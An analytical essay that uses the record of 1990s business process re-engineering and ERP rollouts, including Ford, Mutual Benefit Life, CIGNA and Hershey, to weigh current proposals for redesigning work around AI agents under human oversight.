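# What the failure record of process re-engineering predicts about redesigning work around AI agents

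## What was re-engineering, and what does it mean to rebuild work around AI agents?

Business process re-engineering (BPR, or re-engineering) means redesigning part of a firm's work from scratch, usually around new information technology, to gain large improvements instead of small ones. It was one of the leading management ideas of the 1990s. Large companies used it to rebuild how they paid suppliers, issued insurance policies and filled orders, and many then bought company-wide software with standard processes built in. The results ranged from large gains to abandoned projects. Consultants and researchers now urge firms to redesign their work again around AI agents, which are AI models that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks by themselves instead of only answering questions.

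Advice on rebuilding work around AI agents borrows heavily from re-engineering, so the record of the 1990s is a natural place to look for a forecast. Making that forecast requires knowing what the re-engineers changed in firms and what they failed to consider.

### Starting from the result

Re-engineers worked on business processes. *The New Industrial Engineering* (Davenport and Short, 1990) defined a business process as a set of related tasks that produce a particular result for a customer inside or outside the firm. Ordering goods from a supplier, for example, involves the department that wants the goods, the purchasing office, the loading dock and the accounts department, and often nobody is in charge of all of it. At one manufacturer that Davenport and Short studied, nobody had ever measured the time between a customer's order and the delivery. Each department believed it had optimised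 its own part, but the whole process was still slow.

According to *Revisiting Reengineering*, in the management magazine strategy+business, Michael Hammer coined the word "re-engineering" in 1987. He was a former computer science professor at MIT, working with a small consulting firm, the Index Group. The idea reached a wide audience through his Harvard Business Review article, *Reengineering Work* (Hammer, 1990), which argued that companies had spent heavily on computers and got little back because they used them to speed up procedures designed for paper. They were "paving the cow paths". Most of the delay came from passing work between departments. One insurer estimated that people worked on an application for 17 minutes of the 22 days it spent in the building.

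Hammer advised companies to ask what result a process should produce, set the existing steps aside, and design a new process that assumed the use of shared databases and networks. A redesign team should study the old process enough to understand the purpose of a form, but it did not need to trace the form's route through the company. Hammer called re-engineering "an all-or-nothing proposition with an uncertain result" and thought caution would defeat the exercise.

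Davenport and Short had studied nineteen companies, and their version was milder. They too wanted a clean slate and ambitious targets, but they told firms to measure the old process first, partly to have a baseline and partly to avoid repeating its mistakes. Firms were then to build a prototype of the new process and pilot it, perhaps through parallel running, which means operating the old and new processes together and comparing the results. The disagreement between the two articles matters because a firm that changes everything at once has nothing to fall back on if the new design is wrong. *Revisiting Reengineering* supported this objection with a comparison from Hammer's own field, arguing that programmers spend about half their effort finding and removing errors and that an all-or-nothing project leaves no time for that.

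### Ford stops the mismatches

Hammer's best-known example is the Ford department that paid suppliers. In the early 1980s it employed more than 500 people in North America, and managers thought new computers would let them cut about a fifth of the staff. Then they looked at Mazda, which did the same job with five people. After adjusting for Mazda's smaller size, Ford estimated that its department was five times as big as it should have been.

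Under the old procedure, the department received three documents for each purchase: a copy of the order from the purchasing office, a receiving document from the dock and an invoice from the supplier. Clerks had to match 14 items of data across them before Ford could pay. If the documents disagreed, a clerk had to hold the payment, investigate and produce more paper. The department spent most of its time on these mismatches.

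In Ford's new process, the purchasing office enters each order in a database and sends no copies. When goods arrive, a clerk on the dock looks for a matching open order. If there is one, the clerk accepts the goods and records the receipt. The computer then matches the part number, unit of measure and supplier code, and prepares the payment. If no order matches, the clerk sends the goods back. Ford asked its suppliers to stop sending invoices. Hammer reported that headcount fell by 75% where the new process was in place, and Davenport and Short wrote that Ford had eliminated three quarters of the jobs.

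The headcount figure made the case famous, but the more useful lesson is that Ford needed fewer clerks because it had removed the source of the mismatches they resolved. Without an invoice, there was one fewer document to disagree with the others, and Ford turned away any delivery that had no order behind it. If Ford had dismissed the clerks while the three documents kept arriving, the mismatches would have continued with nobody to resolve them.

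Checking continued, but it moved to the dock and became part of the receiving clerk's job. It was a formal check, meaning a control that the process design names. Receiving clerks had to learn to use terminals and decide whether to accept a shipment, and purchasing agents had to make sure that the order was right, including the payment address. Hammer wrote that Ford's financial information became more accurate but gave no error rates, which weakens the evidence.

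### One case manager at Mutual Benefit Life

At Mutual Benefit Life, an American insurer, an application for a policy went through as many as 30 steps, five departments and 19 people, and typically took 5 to 25 days. The company's president demanded a 60% improvement in productivity. The redesign team abolished the existing job definitions and made one person, a case manager, responsible for each application from its arrival to the issue of the policy. Case managers could do this because their workstations gave them access to data from across the company and ran an expert system, a program that applies rules drawn from specialists' knowledge. In difficult cases they consulted a senior underwriter or a physician, but kept control of the file. Hammer reported that average turnaround fell to two to five days, the company eliminated 100 field office jobs, and case managers could handle more than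 twice the previous volume of new applications.

Davenport and Short described the same redesign in the same summer, but their figures were different. They reported 40 steps, more than 100 people, 12 functional areas and a productivity goal of 40%. The project was still a pilot in their account, and senior managers were confident of reaching the goal within months. The two sets of figures may cover different parts of the business or different dates, but neither is safe to rely on. Davenport and Short also reported that the company learned during the pilot that the case manager could not do everything alone. It had to add specialists such as lawyers and medical directors for some cases, along with pooled clerical help.

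The insurer failed in July 1991, when it asked New Jersey's regulators to take control after a run by policyholders and heavy losses on commercial property, which made up $5.1 billion, or nearly 40%, of its assets, according to the Los Angeles Times story *Mutual Benefit Insurance Fails After Run on Assets* (1991). Pension funds accounted for about 94% of the money withdrawn in the first half of that year, according to the newspaper's follow-up story, *Mutual Benefit Was Victim of Panic* (1991). These problems were unrelated to how the company processed applications, so the collapse is not evidence for or against the redesign.

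Expert systems were the commercial AI of their day, and American Express, like Mutual Benefit, built a process around one. Davenport and Short described how the company put the knowledge of its best credit authorisers into a program called the Authorizer's Assistant. Annual credit losses fell by $7 million, the average authorisation took 25% less time, and wrongful refusals of credit fell by 30%. American Express improved cost, speed and quality together by writing down its experts' judgement before relying on the machine.

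### What the principles assumed

Hammer drew seven principles from such cases. Firms should organise jobs around outcomes instead of tasks, and let the people who need a result produce it themselves. Whoever generates information should also process it. Firms should treat scattered resources as though they were in one place, and link parallel activities while they are under way. They should let the people doing the work make decisions, build controls into the process, and record each piece of information only once, at its source.

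The advice about decisions and controls did the most to shrink organisations. Accountants, auditors and supervisors had checked other people's work, and managers had handled exceptions, the cases that a process does not cover and someone must resolve by judgement. Hammer expected people with databases and expert systems to control their own work, which would let companies remove whole layers of checking. His article treats handoffs between departments only as a cause of delay and error. He did not ask whether the second or third person to handle a file sometimes noticed a mistake they were not responsible for finding. Such informal checks, by definition, do not appear in process diagrams.

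Hammer's explanation of where inefficient processes come from has a similar gap. A founder hands a chore to an employee, who improvises. As the business grows, special cases and quick fixes pile up, and each generation of staff passes them to the next. In one of his examples, a firm sends its foreign accounts to the corner desk because, 20 years earlier, Mary spoke French and sat there. The example is persuasive because Mary and the French business are both gone. But some fixes that accumulate over 20 years must address problems that still occur, and the people who apply them may never have written them down. These unwritten fixes are tacit knowledge, meaning things workers know how to do but have not recorded and often cannot fully state. A team that studies only the purpose of a process can miss them, however well it understands that purpose.

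### From manifesto to packaged software

Hammer and James Champy, a co-founder of the Index Group, published a bestselling book on re-engineering in 1993. *Business Process Reengineering* (Balachandran, 1999) cites a survey by the consultancy CSC Index in which 69% of US companies had some re-engineering initiative in place by 1994. "Some initiative" is a loose test, and CSC Index, which was the Index Group under a new owner, sold re-engineering. The survey covered 600 companies in North America and Europe, according to *Bigger is better in reengineering, study finds* (American Banker). In a 1996 survey by the pollster Louis Harris, 60% of companies reported a formal re-engineering project in the previous two years, mainly to cut costs.

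That motive blurred the meaning of the term. Thomas Davenport, who co-wrote *The New Industrial Engineering*, later recalled visiting the telephone company Pacific Bell around 1994, when it announced 10,000 layoffs "through reengineering". He said its process designs were nowhere near complete enough to show how many people the work would need. From 1995, Hammer, Champy and Davenport all apologised in public for forgetting about people. The famous estimate of how often re-engineering failed is doubtful and needs separate treatment.

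Meanwhile, re-engineering was also spreading through enterprise resource planning (ERP) systems, software packages that run a firm's orders, stock, accounts and payroll from one database. Davenport (1998), in *Putting the Enterprise into the Enterprise System*, describes a sales representative in Paris who enters a customer's order on a laptop. The system checks the customer's credit, schedules the shipment, reserves materials, orders parts, books assembly time in a factory in Taiwan, credits the representative's commission and updates the company's accounts. The software applies one of Hammer's principles, that information should be entered only once, but an error in that entry can affect every later step.

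In 1990 Davenport and Short expected firms to write most of this software themselves, since the packages then on sale served single departments. By 1998 about 40% of companies with revenues above $1 billion had installed an ERP system, according to a trade press figure cited in *The Enterprise System Experience* (Markus and Tanis, 2000). Sales at SAP, the largest vendor, grew from under $500 million in 1992 to about $3.3 billion in 1997. Many firms bought packages to escape the year 2000 date problem in their old programs. Others wanted the "best practices" that vendors had built in. Markus and Tanis linked this motive directly to Hammer, because few companies had managed to redesign all their processes and vendors were selling processes already redesigned.

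Firms had once decided how they wanted to work and then fitted software to that. With ERP systems, as Davenport observed, they often had to change the business to fit the package, and the vendor defined which practices were "best". One company had long shipped urgent orders to its most important customers by giving them stock already allocated to someone else, but its new system did not allow this. In re-engineering, a firm was supposed to rethink its own work, whereas an ERP system supplied a general design from outside, and firms had to drop local habits that did not fit or keep them as workarounds. After the cutover, when they stopped using the old system and depended on the new one, some firms found that they could not ship goods.

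### Agents run the process, people govern it

The proposal to rebuild work around AI agents starts from a change in what software can do. In Microsoft's description of programming tools, a person writes a specification and hands over an entire task, and the agent plans the work, carries it out, runs tests and tries again when something fails. The person sets the aims and limits and judges the finished product. Mutual Benefit's expert system supported a case manager who made the decisions, whereas an agent can make a decision and act on it.

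Rothschild, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *From Augmentation to Reconstruction*, divide the use of AI into stages. In augmentation, people do their usual tasks with AI's help. In automation, AI does routine tasks, but the forms, queues and approvals around them stay. In reconstruction, the firm rebuilds the workflow by dropping steps, reordering them, or turning them into rules that software enforces and auditors can inspect. For a single process, this means redesigning it around agents, which do most of the steps while people set goals, handle exceptions or review results.

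Rothschild and colleagues at Microsoft Research compare rebuilding work around AI agents to the electrification of factories, where swapping steam engines for electric motors brought modest gains until owners rearranged the factory floor. They expect a productivity J-curve, in which a firm's measured performance falls while it reorganises and rises later. They say this reconstruction is still early and uneven, with software development furthest along.

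The rest of the advice closely resembles Hammer's. DeMent (2026), in *AI productivity starts with redesigning the work*, says that companies organise around expertise instead of outcomes, and that every handoff gives the process another chance to break. Hammer's first principle makes the same point for the same reason. In an article on agents by the consulting firm Deloitte, a former head of AI strategy at Intel tells companies not to "simply pave the cow path". Katherine Kellogg and Rama Ramakrishnan, writing in MIT Sloan's *Stop debating automation vs. augmentation* in October 2026, see people increasingly supervising and governing systems that carry out large parts of a workflow alone. McKinsey describes banks that already run mortgage and compliance processes with "squads" of agents under human oversight, though this does not show what the banks have gained.

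The fullest current counterpart to Hammer's article comes from the consulting firm BCG, which urges companies to stop automating broken processes. Its example is a five-step loan approval. Most teams would speed up the risk assessment, but if AI can assess risk in seconds, the lender can replace the five steps with three routes: instant approval for low-risk applications, joint review by AI and a person for medium-risk ones, and an analyst's full attention for the rest.

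| | Hammer, 1990 | BCG, on agents |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | The desired outcome, with the old steps set aside | A blank page and "unlimited AI capability" |
| Routine decisions | One employee with a database and an expert system | Agents, within rules that people write |
| Hard cases | The employee consults a specialist and keeps control | Software sorts cases on arrival and sends the hard ones to people |
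| Controls | Inside the process, with fewer supervisors | Access limits, human approvals and a log of every agent action |
| Introduction | All or nothing | Agents only observe and recommend for 60 to 90 days, then act with approval, then gain scope as the evidence allows |

Two of the differences favour the newer proposal. BCG's staged introduction is closer to Davenport and Short than to Hammer, and the log gives a firm a record of what the process did in each case, which a department of clerks rarely kept. The other large difference is who makes the judgements. Hammer wanted to move decisions down to the employee doing the work, on the model of Mutual Benefit's case manager. In BCG's version, agents do what the case manager did, while the underwriter who used to review every application writes the approval rules, audits the outcomes and looks at the exceptions. BCG tells firms to ask for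 only the human judgement they cannot replace, and warns that looking for every place where people should stay involved preserves too much of the old process. BCG says that sorting cases on arrival at one large US insurer cut the number that needed full review by more than 60%.

Davenport, who was involved in the first round of re-engineering, returned to the subject in *Why It's Hard to Redesign Work Processes with AI*. The article supports redesign, preferably of large processes that cross departments. But it warns that designing a new process is much easier than getting people, skills and systems to work with it, and that some companies are again laying people off and calling it transformation.

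The claim that most needs testing is that a good agentic process will need far fewer checks. Jesse, Shah and Singh (2026) expect this because agents remove the human uncertainty behind questions such as "Did I forget something?", and they expect significantly fewer frontline employees as a result. Their article, *Scaling AI Requires New Processes, Not Just New Tools*, also from BCG, describes an industrial goods company that designed its handling of customers' requests for quotes so that agents would resolve about 70% alone, with people helping on 20% and working intensively on the remaining 10%.

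The same reasoning worked at Ford, where removing the source of errors left less work for the people who caught them. It applies to errors that came from a clerk forgetting or mishearing something, but not to those caused by a customer asking for the wrong part, an out-of-date price in the database, or the agent itself. The redesign doesn't remove the sources of those errors, so the firm has to know who used to catch them before it decides how many people it can spare.

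## How often did re-engineering fail?

A forecast of how redesigning work around AI agents will go would ideally start from how often comparable projects failed. The famous figure for re-engineering is a 70% failure rate. The two men who first published a version of that figure called it a guess, and a researcher who later looked for evidence for it found none. Better evidence exists, but it measures different things, and most of it is more favorable to re-engineering than the 70% figure.

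### Tracing the 70%

In their 1993 book, *Reengineering the Corporation*, Michael Hammer and James Champy gave an "unscientific estimate" that as many as 50% to 70% of organisations that tried re-engineering did not get the dramatic results they intended (quoted in Cook, 2020, *Debunked*). The estimate covered only re-engineering, and its test was strict, because a firm that set out to halve its costs but cut them by a third would have missed its target.

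Other writers soon dropped the qualifications. In *Reengineering the Hot New Managing Tool*, published in Fortune in August, Stewart (1993) wrote that "by one estimate" 50% to 70% of efforts missed their goals, but did not name the estimators or mention that they had guessed. The consulting firm Bain's *The users guide to reengineering* credited Hammer with the figure and put the chance of success at only 30%. In *Multiple personalities*, Pruijt (1998) stated that 50% to 70% of all efforts "fail" and took this as a sign that re-engineering was a fad.

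In 2000 Michael Beer and Nitin Nohria applied the number to organisational change of every kind, writing in the Harvard Business Review that "the brutal fact is that about 70% of all change initiatives fail". They gave no source, so it is impossible to tell whether they had Hammer's guess in mind.

Mark Hughes's *Do 70 per cent of all organizational change initiatives really fail?* (2011) examined five publications that gave a 70% failure rate and concluded that no valid and reliable evidence supported the number. According to StrategyU's *Do 70% of change initiatives really fail?*, the five came from Hammer and Champy, Beer and Nohria, Bain, McKinsey, and John Kotter of Harvard Business School.

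Kotter's 1995 article is titled *Leading Change: Why Transformation Efforts Fail*, but Hughes (2022), in *Reflections*, pointed out that its text describes a few great successes, a few utter failures and a majority in between, tilted towards the low end. Hughes also found that the editors of a 2021 special issue of the journal *Human Relations* had cited his own 2011 paper to support the statement that most change initiatives fail in some way. He asked for a correction, and the journal refused, saying that a text can bear several interpretations. Hughes had a grievance, since the same editors had rejected his submission, but the sentences he reprints do misuse his paper. He thinks a universal failure rate is not worth looking for, because results depend on the setting and on when somebody measures them, and he does not argue that change usually succeeds.

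Academic studies of re-engineering also repeated the figure. *Do business process reengineering projects payoff?* (Ozcelik, 2010), which has some of the best statistics on the subject, refers in its introduction to "a series of studies in the early 1990s" that found a failure rate of nearly 70%. One of the two works it cites for this is *Revisiting Reengineering*, the magazine article in strategy+business.

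Hammer disowned the figure in 1995. In *The Reengineering Revolution*, he and Steven Stanton complained that others had distorted a simple description, and wrote, "There is no inherent success or failure rate for reengineering." Hammer had reason to dislike the number because he made his living from re-engineering, but he was right that re-engineering had no fixed failure rate. A past failure rate can still inform a forecast if it comes from counting a known set of cases. Hammer and Champy had offered no such count.

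### Surveys from mostly failed to never failed

Consultants and researchers did ask firms how their projects had gone. The answers vary enormously, mainly because the questions did.

The worst results come from surveys by Arthur D. Little, a consulting firm. Scott-Morgan (1994), in *Learning the unwritten rules of organizational change*, reported from the firm's survey of European and American companies that three quarters of major change initiatives had failed, but that figure covered quality programmes, mergers and downsizing as well as re-engineering. Ozcelik cites another of the firm's surveys, in which executives judged only their re-engineering projects and most were dissatisfied, though their processes may still have improved.

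The CSC Index survey of 1994 comes closest to a count of finished projects. Davenport reported its results for 99 of them in Fast Company in 1995, with mediocre projects counted among the failures. CSC Index also found, in its results for 47 North American banks, that less ambitious projects missed their goals more often and by wider margins. An analyst at the research firm Tower Group told American Banker that this surprised her, because her firm had found that very high goals sometimes did harm. CSC Index sold ambitious re-engineering, so its finding about ambition needs more support than it has.

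PM Network's *Reengineering increases productivity and empowers employees* (1995) reported a telephone survey of 100 of the largest American industrial companies, of which 83 had re-engineered. The interviewers spoke to the person in charge of re-engineering decisions. A company that sold outsourcing services paid for the survey. Fewer respondents reported higher profits than reported better cost efficiency. More than two thirds of the companies reported harm to the workforce, most often fear of losing jobs.

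For *Testing Hammer and Stanton's Reengineering-Success Diagnostic*, Murphy, Seddon and Staples (2000) wrote to 1,000 of the largest organisations in Australia. About 650 did not answer, 196 replied that they had never re-engineered, and 155 returned a questionnaire. No respondent classed a project as a failure, but they were senior managers and project leaders judging their own work, and Murphy and colleagues suspected that some had used the word "re-engineering" for milder changes.

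| Source | Who judged | What they judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hammer and Champy, 1993 | The authors, by guess | Whether firms got the dramatic results they intended | 50–70% did not |
| Arthur D. Little, cited by Ozcelik | Executives | Satisfaction with the outcome | 85% not satisfied |
| CSC Index, 1994 | Surveyed companies | 99 completed projects | 67% mediocre, marginal or failed |
| PM Network, 1995 | Executives in charge of re-engineering at 83 firms | Benefits to the company | 61% reported better cost efficiency, 42% higher profitability |
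| Murphy and colleagues, 2000 | 133 senior managers and 95 project leaders | Success on a five-point scale | 80% and 83% rated success, none failure |

*An Examination of Business Process Reengineering Techniques* (McDonnell, 1995) is a small US Air Force survey. Its introduction repeats the 70% figure from a secondary source, but the paper reports a "surprisingly high success rate" among the projects surveyed.

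The same project can be counted as a success or a failure. Pacific Bell, the telephone company whose layoffs Davenport described, redesigned how it filled orders for Centrex, a telephone service for businesses. An order often involved 11 computer systems and 8 to 10 people. The design team wanted to cut internal costs by 75% to 80%, deliver orders without errors, and finish in about 18 months. In *The Reality of Business Reengineering*, Stoddard, Jarvenpaa and Littlejohn (1996) found that five of the seven regions were running pilots by the end of 1993. Costs had fallen by roughly 35% to 50% in the regions that could measure them, and more than 90% of customers were satisfied. But no region had reached the original goals, and the full introduction looked likely to take 30 to 36 months.

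By Hammer and Champy's test, the Centrex project is among the 50% to 70% that failed. An executive vice president nevertheless called it "an enormous success", and a manager who had cut costs by half would have good reason to agree.

GTE, another telephone company, was in a similar position in 1993. Before its redesign, repair clerks fixed the fault during the customer's call about 0.5% of the time. After the redesign they did so 30% of the time, and the company was aiming for 70%.

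### Faster processes and flat profits

A redesign can also improve a process by every measure and do little for the firm. John Hagel of McKinsey told Stewart that an audit of clients' projects had found many cases where the cost and duration of a process fell by 60% to 80%, with only "very modest effects" on the business unit. Three of his colleagues, Gene Hall, Jim Rosenthal and Judy Wade, published a fuller study, *How to Make Reengineering Really Work*, in the Harvard Business Review in 1993. They looked at projects in more than 100 companies, examined 20 in depth, and found the same pattern of processes improving while profits barely moved.

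Part of the explanation is that firms often chose processes "too narrowly defined" to affect overall performance, as Hall observed in a passage quoted by Murphy and colleagues. If paying suppliers accounts for 4% of a division's costs, a redesign that cuts those costs by 75%, the same percentage by which Ford cut headcount, lowers the division's total by 3%. A small fall in prices would cancel that saving, and the cost of the project might too. Stewart describes an office-products company that designed an excellent new way of handling orders, then learned that the hardware, software and training would cost $1 billion.

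Customers may also not want the improvement. A computer company in Stewart's article spent tens of millions of dollars making its sales force more expert, then found that most customers cared about price. Pruijt describes how UPS sped up its delivery rounds and supervised its drivers more closely, then learned that customers cared less about a prompt 10:30 delivery than about talking to the driver. UPS then hired more drivers and gave them more time. In redesigning for speed, it had treated conversations that were valuable to the firm as waste.

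Sometimes a firm changes one part of its work but not the other parts which that work depends on. Anitesh Barua and Andrew Whinston's *Getting the Most out of Re-engineering*, in strategy+business, describes a credit card company that let its customer service staff make important credit decisions, but they still had to search several old systems one by one to see a customer's full record. Frito Lay at first changed who made decisions and how it rewarded them, but its computers could not share information across the company and its management controls did not fit the new structure. The changes missed their targets. Barua and Whinston call such factors complementary, meaning that changing them together is worth more than the sum of changing each alone.

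### Comparing each firm with its own past

Yasin Ozcelik looked for the effects of re-engineering in company accounts rather than in surveys, which record opinions. He started with the 1998 Fortune 1000, a list of the largest American companies, and dropped firms with missing data, which left 832 with figures from 1984 to 2004. He then searched news databases for announcements of re-engineering projects and found 93 firms that had carried one out between 1985 and 2000.

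Firms that re-engineer may have been better managed, or in worse trouble, from the start, so comparing the 93 with the other 739 directly would mislead. Ozcelik therefore used a method called fixed effects, which tests whether a firm did better in the years after its project than in its other years. This removes the effect of anything permanent about the firm, such as its line of business. A separate adjustment for each calendar year removes the effect of booms and recessions that hit every firm. Ozcelik also adjusted for changes in the number of employees, spending on computers and advertising, market share, and industry conditions.

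He measured sales per employee, return on assets (income divided by everything the firm owns) and return on equity (income divided by the shareholders' stake). None differed reliably from its usual level while projects were under way. All three were higher after completion, by more than chance would readily explain.

The size of the increase is hard to determine because Ozcelik modeled the effect as growing with the logarithm of the firm's headcount and did not state the unit. For a firm with 20,000 employees, his estimate implies about 4% more sales per employee if he measured headcount in individual people, and a little over 1% if he measured it in thousands. Either way, the average gain is far smaller than the dramatic improvement that re-engineers promised.

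Ozcelik then split the projects by scope. Performance after completion was significantly higher on all three measures for the 37 projects within a single function. The estimates for the 56 projects that crossed functions were positive but smaller, and none was statistically significant. He suggested the risk of failure may rise once a project passes a certain breadth. That would be a problem for Hammer's view that the big gains lay in the handoffs between departments.

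The finding is weaker than it looks, partly because Ozcelik did not report a test of whether the gap between the two groups was larger than chance would explain. He also sorted projects by what they seemed likely to affect. His examples of single-function projects are specific, such as redesigning records management or labour scheduling, while his cross-functional examples include "restructuring" and a strategic rethink to cut costs. Some of the 56 may have been general cost-cutting. As Pruijt argued, the re-engineering label covered several different things, including downsizing, so the comparison may partly be between process redesign and layoffs.

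This also eases the apparent conflict with the McKinsey consultants, who blamed narrow projects for disappointing profits. They considered a project narrow if the process it redesigned made up too little of a business unit's costs or of its value to customers. A project inside one department can still be broad by that standard, for example at a firm whose main expense is its sales force.

The sample has other limits, some of which Ozcelik acknowledges. He could identify only projects that firms had announced. His 93 re-engineering firms are 11% of the sample, far below the share that reported an initiative to CSC Index. Even allowing for that survey's loose criteria, many of the 739 firms in his comparison group had probably re-engineered without announcing it. If those projects helped, his estimate of the gain is too low, but if firms mostly announced the projects they were proud of, it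 is too high.

The 1998 list also leaves out every firm that had collapsed, merged or shrunk by then, including any that re-engineering had damaged badly. Some firms re-engineer in a crisis and would have recovered anyway. Fixed effects don't control for this because a crisis is temporary. Ozcelik calls his results correlations and notes that some projects behind the favourable average may have failed.

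### The fall in the first year

Ozcelik returned to the question with two colleagues in *Productivity and Performance Effects of Business Process Reengineering* (Altinkemer, Ozcelik and Ozdemir, 2011), using data for 1987 to 2008. They used both fixed effects and first differencing, which looks at changes from one year to the next. Return on assets dropped significantly in the year a project began. In the fixed-effects estimates, performance and productivity then improved, but by less as time went on. Returns fell further at the start of enterprise-wide projects than at the start of projects within one function, with no clear sign of larger gains afterwards. The researchers suggested that very ambitious projects sometimes fail badly.

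One explanation for the early fall is the productivity J-curve. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson proposed it to explain why a major new technology can have little visible effect on national productivity figures for years. A firm that adopts one must also train people, write new procedures and reorganise its work. These efforts will bring in income for years, but the accounts mostly record them as current costs rather than as assets. Measured performance is therefore too low while firms are making these changes and too high later, when they draw on the unrecorded assets.

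The idea also applies to a single firm's return on assets. Training is a large expense in re-engineering, and Ozcelik cites an estimate that firms may need to raise their training budgets by 30% to 50%. This spending reduces the current year's income, but the resulting skills don't appear on the balance sheet.

But income would also fall if the new process were losing orders or driving good people out. In the first year, the accounts of a firm that is investing can look like those of a firm that is damaging itself, and managers of either can say that they are at the bottom of the J-curve. Only a later recovery distinguishes them. The firms that Altinkemer and colleagues studied did recover on average, which favours the J-curve for firms as a group but doesn't show whether any particular firm was following it.

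The fall is not inevitable, either. Ozcelik's earlier study found none during implementation, perhaps because it averaged results over all the years of a project, which could hide one bad year. At Blue Cross of Washington and Alaska, a health insurer, the chief executive told her consultants that each stage had to save enough to pay for the next. According to Stewart, productivity in handling claims rose 20% in 15 months.

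### CIGNA, a success with many misses

The insurer CIGNA is among the best documented successes. *Business Reengineering at CIGNA Corporation* (Caron, Jarvenpaa and Stoddard, 1994) describes its programme from 1989 to 1993. The company completed more than 20 projects, saved over $100 million, and got back two to three dollars for every dollar it spent. Raymond Caron was the company's chief information officer and coached the programme, so this is partly an insider's account. He told Stewart that anyone putting a new design into practice would have nights "when you go home and get sick".

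The same article puts the failure rate of re-engineering at 50%, which is consistent with the savings. A firm can fail at half its projects and still gain from the programme if the successful ones earn more than the others lose. To decide whether to try re-engineering, a firm needs to know the failure rate, how much each failure costs, and whether it can stop a bad project before the old process is gone.

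### Which rate to carry forward

If failure means falling short of the dramatic target, half or more is a reasonable working figure for how often re-engineering failed. Hammer and Champy's guess, the CSC Index count and the CIGNA article all support it, though a project could fail by this definition and still produce a large improvement, as Pacific Bell's did. The figure is rough, and it comes from consultants and managers with an interest in the subject. It also depends on the targets firms chose for themselves, so projects with more modest targets would "fail" less often without performing any better.

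If failure means that the firm as a whole gained nothing, no failure rate is available. The panel studies give averages, which are modestly favourable for large companies that announced their projects and were still large in 1998. The evidence is firmer for projects inside one function than for those that crossed several, and it also gives firm reason to expect a poor first year. Failure rates now quoted for AI projects raise the same difficulty, because the share of projects that missed a target cannot be compared with the share that never raised profits.

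None of these surveys or panel studies separately counted the hardest kind of failure, in which the new process works worse than the old one and the firm cannot easily go back. This kind of failure therefore has no base rate, and the evidence has to come from individual firms where it happened.

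## Why did new company-wide software stop some firms from shipping goods?

The clearest examples of failures that firms could not easily undo come from the company-wide (ERP) systems installed in the 1990s. In the autumn of 1999 the American chocolate maker Hershey Foods had strong orders and growing stocks, but could not get the chocolate to its customers on time. FoxMeyer, a drug wholesaler, kept shipping after it opened an automated warehouse in 1995, but it lost track of what it had shipped and went bankrupt the next year. Both firms' accounts quantify part of the damage, so the evidence for these two cases is firmer than for most stories about such software.

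### Adopting the package's way of working

A firm that installs an ERP system redesigns its processes, even if it only meant to replace its computers. Davenport quotes an executive as saying, "SAP isn't a software package; it's a way of doing business." R/3, SAP's main product at the time, had more than 3,000 tables in which a firm could choose between options, such as ways of valuing stock. Dell spent over a year making these choices. A firm that wanted something the tables didn't offer could rewrite some of the vendor's code or connect an old system to the new one. Either option took time and money, and made it harder for the parts of the system to share information.

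Most firms changed their work to fit the software instead. Davenport imagined a manufacturer that delivers spare parts 25% faster than its competitors, often because its staff go around the formal procedures. An ERP system could force them into a more orderly, less flexible process. Customers pay a premium for the speed these shortcuts bring, even though the shortcuts look like indiscipline on a process chart. Compaq, which made personal computers, worried about losing a similar advantage and wrote its own forecasting and order software, at considerably greater cost than the vendor's modules.

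The shared database also lets one wrong entry spread to every department. Before, staff often had to key the same figures into several systems, which was slow and added errors, but it meant that a person saw the figure each time. The chemicals company Elf Atochem removed layers of these "information middlemen" partly to reduce errors, and it may well have succeeded. But removing them also leaves fewer people with a reason to look at a wrong stock count before it reaches shipping and billing.

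Firms accepted these risks because the gains could be large. Autodesk, which makes design software, had taken an average of two weeks to deliver an order. With its ERP system, it shipped 98% of orders within 24 hours. IBM's storage division cut the time to ship a replacement part from 22 days to three.

### Hershey's undelivered chocolate

Hershey decided in 1996 to replace its patchwork of old systems. It chose R/3, together with a supply chain package from Manugistics and customer management software from Siebel. According to the trade magazine Manufacturing Automation, the recommended schedule was 48 months, but Hershey demanded 30 to finish before 2000, and the project team cut corners on testing. The finance magazine CFO reported that the launch then slipped from April to July 1999, which used up the quiet months when Hershey could have fixed problems.

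Hershey switched to the new software in phases, according to the annual report in Hershey Foods' *Schedule 14A Information*. The first phase, in January 1999, covered purchasing, payments to suppliers, the general ledger, production reporting and factory stocks. The second began in July and covered customers' orders, billing, transport planning, electronic messages to warehouses, stocks of finished goods and customers' payments. Almost every step between receiving an order and collecting the money therefore changed over in a single cutover, at the start of the peak shipping season for Halloween and Christmas.

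In a September press release filed with Hershey Foods' *Form 8-K* (1999), the chairman, Kenneth Wolfe, said that orders were strong but the company could not fill them completely or on time. He expected the company to be back on schedule by the second half of October, and its earnings for the year to be 8% to 10% below the previously expected $2.40 a share. On 28 December, Hershey Foods (1999) reported that its service had improved significantly, but that customers had ordered less that month, partly because of the earlier failures. It said earnings could fall by up to another 10 cents a share.

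Hershey's accounts for the year are consistent with a company that could not ship its goods. Inventories rose by $109 million, mostly in raw materials and finished goods. Sales fell by 2.8%, excluding the pasta business that Hershey had sold in January. Customers deducted more from their invoices and paid later, mainly because of errors in shipping and billing. Shoppers had not lost interest, as retail sales of Hershey's brands grew faster than the American confectionery market that year. Just Food reported third-quarter sales of $1,067 million in 1999 and $1,197 million in 2000, though some of that difference is ordinary growth.

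Hershey's trouble seems to have arisen partly because the software could not handle the places where the company kept its chocolate. Before each holiday rush, Hershey stored candy wherever it found room, including rented warehouses and spare rooms in its factories, according to SupplyChainBrain's *Hershey's Bitter Lesson in ERP Implementation* (2008). Dash (2002), in *hershey's back on track*, gives the same explanation, drawn from a Baseline magazine investigation, that the software assumed tightly controlled stock stacked neatly in a warehouse. An order system cannot promise customers the goods in a spare room that nobody has set up as a storage location. Before the new software, a worker who remembered where the pallets had gone could make up for that gap.

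This account is plausible, but it comes from brief retellings in the trade press and a blog. Hershey also blamed a shortage of space. A large acquisition in December 1996 had increased the number of items it sold by 30%, and its distribution system was already under strain in 1998, a year before the July cutover. Another article from SupplyChainBrain described a network of 24 distribution centres and smaller warehouses. Many of the overflow buildings could only store products because they lacked the space and information systems to assemble orders, so staff shuttled goods back and forth. Hershey was therefore already relying heavily on improvisation, with little room for more, when it introduced the new software.

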